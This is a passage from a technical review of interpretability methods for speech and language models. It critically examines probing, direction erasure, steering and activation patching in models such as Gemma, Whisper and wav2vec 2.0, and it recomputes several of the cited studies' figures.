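In the models discussed so far, the decoder receives sound that an encoder has already processed. Gemma-4-12B has no encoder, so its decoder has to process the sound itself, starting from a single linear map of each slice of the waveform. Rahul and colleagues probed all 48 decoder layers with TIMIT recordings. The measures in the table are R² for pitch and loudness, accuracy for the speaker, and macro-F1 for the rest.

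| Property | Best layer | Score there | Layers within 5% of the best score | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 4 | 0.93 | 3–4 | 0.24 |
| Loudness | 5 | 0.94 | 2–7 | 0.03 |
| Speaker | 6 | 99.7% | 3–8 | 0.4% |
| Voicing | 7 | 0.87 | 2–13 | 0.62 |
| Phone | 11 | 0.65 | 8–11 | 0.08 |
| Word onset | 11 | 0.76 | 8–12 | not reported |

The order resembles the one in speech encoders, with properties of the sound first and phones later. Many of the ranges overlap, so the table supports a gradual shift better than separate steps. The peak for phones comes less than a quarter of the way through the network. That is much earlier than in the encoders of Whisper or wav2vec 2.0, but the relative depths are not comparable because no language model follows those encoders.

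A linear probe for pitch had an R² of −0.02 on the decoder's input, although the waveform contains pitch. A sound wave swings between positive and negative, and a slice can begin anywhere in the swing, so any weighted sum of the measurements averages about zero, whatever the pitch. A linear probe therefore needs some nonlinear processing first, and layers with random weights might provide part of it. Rahul and colleagues did not probe an untrained copy of Gemma, so it is unclear how much of the rise in R² over the first four layers is due to training.

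Phones become much harder to decode after layer 11, and their score falls to 0.13 at layer 24. Speaker identification has dropped to 1.6 per cent by that layer, but pitch still has an R² of 0.46. Rahul and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers make fine distinctions less accessible while preserving broader ones such as gender. They report a gender score of 0.998 at the last layer, identical to the peak. However, their table shows the score falling more than 5 per cent below the peak after layer 33, so the last-layer figure may be a copying error.

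Gemma may still hold the phone information even though the phone scores fall. Each decoder state can draw on earlier audio but not on later audio, so anything the model works out about a word has to move to later positions. Rahul and colleagues tested only whether a state reveals the phone in its own slice. A probe that predicted the phone from states several slices later could detect such a shift. To keep text out of the hidden states, the researchers also gave Gemma no instruction, so the deeper layers had no particular task. Placing a request to transcribe before the audio might lead those layers to preserve more about the phones.

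## Interventions: does the model use what a probe decodes?

A probe's score does not depend on the layers above the hidden states it reads. Suppose two recognisers have identical encoders, but only one decoder uses voicing. A voicing probe on the encoder will have the same score for both. We can detect the difference by changing the hidden states and checking the transcripts, but not by improving the probes, controls or baselines.

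The evidence Belinkov reviews is mixed on whether higher probe scores usually indicate greater use by the model. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that a model's predictions tended to follow a property more closely when the property had a shorter description length. Tamkin and colleagues (2020) found that the features with high probing scores were not always the ones that mattered when a model was trained further. Ravichander and colleagues had also shown with their control datasets that networks retain information that is useless for their task.

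### Removing one direction

The simplest intervention uses the probe's own weights. If ŵ is the weight vector of a two-class linear probe, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

is the hidden state without its component in that direction. The researcher makes this change while the model is running, and the later layers continue from h′.

The small voicing probe from the first section had the weights (2, −1). Projecting out this direction moves frame 1 from (2.0, 1.0) to (0.8, 1.6) and frame 7 from (0.5, 2.0) to (0.9, 1.8). The weighted sum 2h₁ − h₂ is now zero for every frame, so the old probe gives all ten a score of −1 and labels them "unvoiced". A new linear probe trained on the altered frames can't detect voicing either. It gets at most six of the ten right, no better than always answering "voiced".

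Projecting out (2, −1) works here because that direction is almost parallel to (1.00, −0.54), the difference between the average voiced frame and the average unvoiced one. When the two directions differ, part of that difference remains after the projection.

The projection also sets the weighted sum to zero, although its average over the ten frames was 1.4. Setting it to 1.4 instead would remove just as much information, but the old probe would then label every frame "voiced". The replacement value an intervention uses can therefore be enough to shift all of a model's answers in one direction.

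*Refit the Probe* uses an even simpler example to show how removal can fail. A network stores a binary property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first number. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can decode y perfectly from the second number. The model then fails if its later layers use the first number, even though y is still there, and is unaffected if they use the second. The researcher can't tell from either outcome whether the model needs y.

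The example depends on an unusual probe. Training the probe with a penalty on large weights would give both numbers equal weight, and projecting out that direction would leave (0, 0). But removal also failed in the paper's experiments, which used small networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd (parity), combining a series of reorderings of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets nest. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe trained after the removal of one direction came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. On the bracket task, a Transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the removal, but the new probe did as well as the original. Without the new probe, a researcher would have attributed the loss to missing information about depth.

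### Removing everything a linear probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection is a form of erasure. The researcher trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then deletes all the collected directions from the running model.

Each round removes one direction for a two-class property, but up to 44 for the Penn Treebank's 45 part-of-speech tags. Deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of what those directions encode, so the drop in performance means little unless researchers compare it with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions.

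In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied erasure to BERT. To test whether BERT needs part-of-speech information to predict words, for example, they removed that information and measured how its predictions changed. Ordinary probing accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for the task. Belinkov summarises the result as showing that removing an easily decoded property can make little difference to word prediction.

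An earlier study seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained a probe to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then used its gradients to adjust a language model's hidden states towards the correct answer. This had only a small effect on word prediction in general but improved performance on sentences designed to test agreement. They concluded that probes can identify features a model uses.

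The two findings are compatible because probes can find such features without always doing so. The 2018 result also shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure. Few words in ordinary text depend on agreement, so an average over all words could make agreement look unimportant even in a model that relies on it.

The two methods also change hidden states in different ways. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) observes that amnesic methods can only remove information, whereas gradient-based ones can alter it but are harder to control. Altering a property has an advantage when the researcher can predict a more specific result than worse performance. For example, changing a hidden state from singular to plural should make the model switch from "is" to "are".

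### How much did erasure cost?

*Refit the Probe* repeated its own experiments using iterative projection. It measured the drop in task accuracy as a share of the model's original margin over chance, so 1 means accuracy fell to chance. The two larger models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, were pretrained on ordinary text and then trained further on the artificial tasks. The table gives averages over four training runs.

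| Model and task | Layer | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Drop | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer, brackets | First of 4 | 32 | not reported | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Small Transformer, parity | Last of 4 | 96 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 10–12 of 12 | 140 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 23–24 of 24 | 255 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
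| Pythia-160M, brackets | 7–11 of 12 | 256 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

The paper concludes that these models depend on information that seemed unimportant when only one direction was removed. Its main text reports that removing one direction reduces performance by no more than 4.9 per cent on the parity and reordering tasks. However, an appendix gives reductions of 19 and 32 per cent for two of the parity models, so the methods may differ less than the main text suggests.

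The parity results are also less informative than they look, because they come from the end of the network. The probe predicts the same parity that the model has to output, from the same hidden states. Only a normalisation step and an output layer follow, and the output layer has the same form as a linear probe. If no linear probe can decode parity at that point, the output layer can hardly do so either. The bracket result for the small Transformer is better evidence, because three more layers follow the one where the directions were removed.

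One run is hard to reconcile with this reasoning. After 23 directions were removed from the last layer of a small Mamba model, a new probe performed at chance (0.514), but the model solved the parity task as well as before. Either the normalisation step made the information available again, or something went wrong with the new probe.

Erasure was mostly incomplete in the larger models. Only 4 of their 16 runs reached chance before hitting the limit of 256 of the 768 available directions, so the paper treats the drops as lower bounds. The drops also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. On brackets, even deleting 256 random directions from Pythia caused a drop of 0.42.

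The random directions may be too weak a control, because the hidden states usually varied tens of times more along a probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting probe directions therefore removes much more of the hidden state. For single directions, the paper also tested random ones with matching variance, and deleting them did almost no damage. It did not report this check for whole sets of directions.

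Erasure removes only what linear probes can find. Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) blocked one kind of nonlinear probe and found that another kind could still recover the information.

The experiments also show that a layer-by-layer survey of probe accuracy may not identify the layer where removing the probe's direction does the most damage. In Pythia, the probe for bracket depth was best at the last layer, with 98.8 per cent accuracy, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier, where it caused a drop of 30 percentage points. In Mamba, too, the layer with the best probe was not the one where removal did the most damage. We therefore can't infer that layer 22 of Whisper's encoder is where accent matters to the transcript just because accent may be easiest to decode there.

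### Large weights, small effects

Researchers can also split a probe's direction into parts instead of removing it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that detects whether a statement is true. They told the model to give incorrect answers when judging factual statements. The probe ranked a true statement above a false one 98 per cent of the time.

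They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is one of 16,384 directions that Tiwari and colleagues call features, and f_i is its strength in this hidden state. If the probe's weights are w, each feature contributes f_i (w · d_i) to the probe's score. They removed several sets of features at layer 20 and counted how often the model switched between "True" and "False".

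| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features that rank high for both the probe and the model's output | 12.1% |
| 16 features with the largest w · d_i | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features best aligned with the probe had only half the effect of those that also ranked high for the model's output. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the geometry of a probe's weights does not identify the features a model uses. This finding is narrower than their title suggests, because the alignment w · d_i leaves out the activation f_i, and a closely aligned feature contributes nothing when it is inactive. When they ranked features by contribution to the probe's score, the top 16 had nearly the same effect as the whole direction, so in this experiment the probe did lead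 to features that affect the model's answers.

The role of those features is less clear. In a test with 800 statements, removing the 16 features in the table's third row changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800, so the removal may have pushed all answers towards "False", as the projection in the voicing example pushed all frames towards "unvoiced". Setting the features to their average strength instead of zero would test this explanation. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model.

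### When probes and answers disagree

Liang and colleagues used probes to decode from eight language models how two parts of a technical drawing were related, and also asked the models to name the relation. On the same pairs, the probes had macro-F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.73, while the models' answers scored 0.03 to 0.34. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8 per cent of the time. Correcting for each model's preference for particular labels raised the answers' scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38.

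As with speaking style in audio-language models, the comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples. Liang and colleagues tested how much this matters by using the same 400 labelled pairs to train probes and to further train three models. The models then scored 0.64 to 0.70, slightly better than the probes (0.61 to 0.63). Very little training was therefore enough to close the gap. The extra training may also have changed the hidden states, so this does not prove that the models already represented the relation and only needed to learn how to express it.

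They also tried steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states to push the model towards a chosen answer. The direction was the difference between the average hidden states for two relations. This direction produced the chosen answer in at most 7.0 per cent of cases, while random directions reached 8.2 per cent. So a property can be easy to decode even if adding this kind of direction doesn't control the output.

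Nadaf reported that steering can work even when the logit lens cannot decode the answer. He steered with function vectors, each the difference between a model's average hidden state on prompts with worked examples of a task and its average on prompts without them. Adding such a vector to Llama-3.1-8B made it name the right capital for 88.0 per cent of countries. Without the vector, the logit lens ranked the right capital among its top ten tokens for only 5.6 per cent of countries, even at its best layer. Of 72 combinations of task and model, ten were steerable but not decodable by the lens, and three were decodable but not steerable.

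These results may be compatible with the idea that models use decodable information. Nadaf suggests that the vector acts as an instruction, such as "name the capital", and that later layers work out the answer. If so, the hidden states need not contain the answer before steering.

Eight of the ten cases are also doubtful. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of them, and the other three concern object colours, where the control was uninformative. The two remaining cases are first letters in one model and synonyms in another.

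A more basic problem with the lens results is that the gap between them and the model's answers may come largely from the scoring. Nadaf reports that after steering, the logit lens had the right capital among its top ten tokens for at most 7.8 per cent of countries, although the same model named it in 88.0 per cent of cases. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own probabilities for the next token, so both figures can be right only if the model's answers usually begin with some other token. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in up to five tokens, but checked the lens only for the first token. The answer scoring is especially lenient for first letters, because a model that merely repeats a word has also output its first letter.

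### Patching

Patching does not require a probe. The researcher runs the model on one input, stores the activation of some component, and inserts it while the model processes a different input. In the notation of Glazer and colleagues, the new activation is

ã = (1 − α) a_orig + α a_ref

where a_orig comes from the input under study and a_ref from the reference input. With α = 1, the reference activation replaces the original completely.

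The choice of reference input determines what a patching result can show. If the two inputs differ in only one sound, such as "zip" and "sip", and patching a component changes the transcript from one word to the other, then that component transmits the difference. If the inputs differ in many ways, the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

The interpretation of a patch also depends on how much of the network follows it. In *Refit the Probe*, patching a single position in the second-last layer of Mamba-130M recovered 97.5 per cent of the difference between two inputs' scores for the correct parity. But the patch transferred the whole hidden state, and only one layer followed before the output, so a high figure was likely whatever form the information took. Patching only part of a hidden state can also mislead. The same paper cites Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), who showed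 that such a patch can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. The model then behaves as if the feature had changed, but through a different mechanism from the usual one.

An intervention experiment should also measure the language model's own output. Liang and colleagues added noise to the description of one part of a drawing, then restored its original activations at layer 4. The probe returned to its original prediction 75 to 84 per cent of the time. This traces how information reaches the probe, but the probe is not part of the language model, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the information.

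### "Cleam pan"

English speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as "cleam pan" because their lips are already closing for the "p", but listeners usually still hear "clean". *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser similarly compensates for the changed sound, using probes, interventions and tests of its transcripts.

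In the first experiment, a speaker deliberately pronounced "clean" as "cleam" before either "pan" or "spoon". In natural speech, only "pan" can cause this change. The experiment used 16 such words, each in several sentences, with 48 recordings per condition. The recogniser transcribed the intended consonant more often in contexts like "pan", but still did so in 40 per cent of recordings with contexts like "spoon".

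This is an intervention on the input. Changing the next word changes how the model transcribes the same consonant, so the model must use something about that word, though not necessarily its sound. It may use how common the word pair is, since a pair's frequency in the training transcripts correlated moderately (0.40) with the probability of the intended consonant. Pouw and colleagues point out that frequency cannot explain every result. The model correctly transcribed "mab brother" as "mad brother", a pair absent from those transcripts, but wrote "greak match" for "great match", which occurs in them 43 times.

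"Cleam" is not a word, so the recogniser could also have corrected it using learned English spelling patterns, which would explain the 40 per cent. It sometimes wrote a different real word, such as "wept" for "wep" in "wet pants".

The probes showed that the hidden states shift from the sound actually spoken to the intended one in the final layers. The interventions suggested that the model needs only minimal cues from the neighbouring sounds to make this shift. The study is stronger than one based on probes alone because all three methods address the same behaviour. The probing result for the last layer adds the least, because the CTC model's linear output layer must distinguish "n" from "m" using the same hidden states. A linear probe there largely repeats what the transcript already shows. The recordings also come from one speaker who exaggerated the change in pronunciation, which is often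 partial in everyday speech.

### "White lice"

Glazer and colleagues studied how context influences transcription by Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio. A synthetic voice read 700 sentences, each containing an unexpected word that sounds like a more plausible one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the plausible word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. For each of these errors, the researchers replaced activations in the components of the encoder and decoder with activations recorded on white noise, and checked whether the spoken word reappeared.

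| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caused by context | 153 | 251 |
| Corrected by a patch in the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Corrected by a patch in the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |
| Corrected by either | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |

They concluded that the encoder contains expectations about meaning that can override the sound. They called the result direct evidence that the influence of meaning originates in the encoder.

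If encoder patches corrected 130 of Whisper's errors, decoder patches corrected 126, and at least one of the two corrected 136, then either patch alone could correct 120. Ten errors could be corrected only in the encoder and six only in the decoder, so these figures do not show that the influence is located in the encoder.

The encoder figure also counts an error as corrected if patching any one encoder component restores the spoken word. Whisper's encoder has 32 layers, each with a self-attention and a feed-forward block, which makes 64 components even without counting attention heads separately. If every patch had an independent 3 per cent chance of restoring the word, at least one would succeed for 86 per cent of errors. Real patches are not independent, but the calculation shows that the total can be high even if no component has a special role.

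The selection of cases adds to the problem, because all 153 started as errors and a patch could only improve the result, never make it worse. Each case also involved two similar words, so a small disturbance might be enough to change which one Whisper produced. Glazer and colleagues could have run the same patches on correctly transcribed sentences and counted how often the right word became wrong. They could also have chosen the best component on half of the errors and tested it on the other half.

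White noise makes the result even harder to interpret. A patch from noise disturbs the encoding of the whole sentence, including the words that make "rice" plausible. If those words become less distinct, the decoder has less context to use and may output "lice" based on its sound. An encoder patch could therefore correct the error even if only the decoder used context to guess the word. A better reference would be the same voice saying "lice" in a sentence where both words are equally likely.

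### Repetition loops

The second set of patching experiments used the same components for every recording. Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a word or phrase. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to cause this. They intervened on one decoder layer at a time, either replacing activations with those from a clean recording without repetition or setting them to zero.

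Only cross-attention, through which the decoder receives the encoder's output, made a difference. Patching it in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76 per cent of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13 per cent. One of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1 per cent by itself. That figure must come from a different set or measure, since no whole number out of 102 gives it.

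This is much better evidence than the result for contextual errors. Changing one fixed component had the same effect on most of the recordings, which is unlikely to be luck even after a search through 32 layers. Changes to self-attention and the feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect, so general disturbance to the model does not explain the effect.

The experiment shows that the loops depend on cross-attention in these layers. It does not show that the patched model transcribes well, because a transcript could stop repeating and still be wrong or incomplete. Glazer and colleagues suggest that engineers could adjust these components without harming ordinary transcription. Testing that would require measuring the word error rate before and after the change, both on the 102 recordings and on normal speech.

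### Skipping the top of the encoder

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether Whisper can use what a probe decodes. They took the hidden states of an intermediate encoder layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation and passed them straight to the decoder. On 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese, layers 0 to 22 mostly led to empty transcripts or isolated punctuation. Some later layers produced fluent sentences that began like the recording and then diverged from it, and layer 30 led to repetition in about 60 per cent of cases. Only the last two layers gave good transcripts.

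The hidden states at layers 22 and 25, where linear probes decode accent and gender best, contain plenty of information about the recording, but the decoder cannot turn them into correct text. This failure does not show that the words are missing, because the decoder never received such states in training. The encoder's remaining layers evidently convert the information into a form the decoder can use. A probe and a decoder can therefore extract completely different information from the same layer.

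### Testing voicing in a recogniser

The Whisper paper uses patching to study the model's components and probes to study properties such as gender and accent, but neither tests whether Whisper uses gender or accent to transcribe speech. To test this, one could erase gender or accent information from Whisper's representations and measure the change in word error rate.

To remove voicing, a researcher would collect directions by iterative projection until new probes, ideally including an MLP, fell to the baseline, then delete those directions from every frame at one encoder layer while Whisper transcribes. Deleting them only from the consonant's frames would not be enough, because each layer mixes information across frames and the neighbouring frames may also reveal voicing. Even after deletion from every frame, later layers might recover voicing from other cues, such as the length of the preceding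 vowel.

The comparison would need random directions that match the deleted ones in number and variance. The choice of test words matters just as much, because context usually settles whether a speaker said "zip" or "sip". The overall error rate might hardly change even if Whisper relied on voicing whenever context didn't help. Isolated word pairs that differ only in voicing would be a more sensitive test. If Whisper began to confuse "zip" with "sip" but still told "sip" from "ship", which differ in another way, the damage would be specific to voicing. If it confused all three, the erasure would probably have removed more than voicing.
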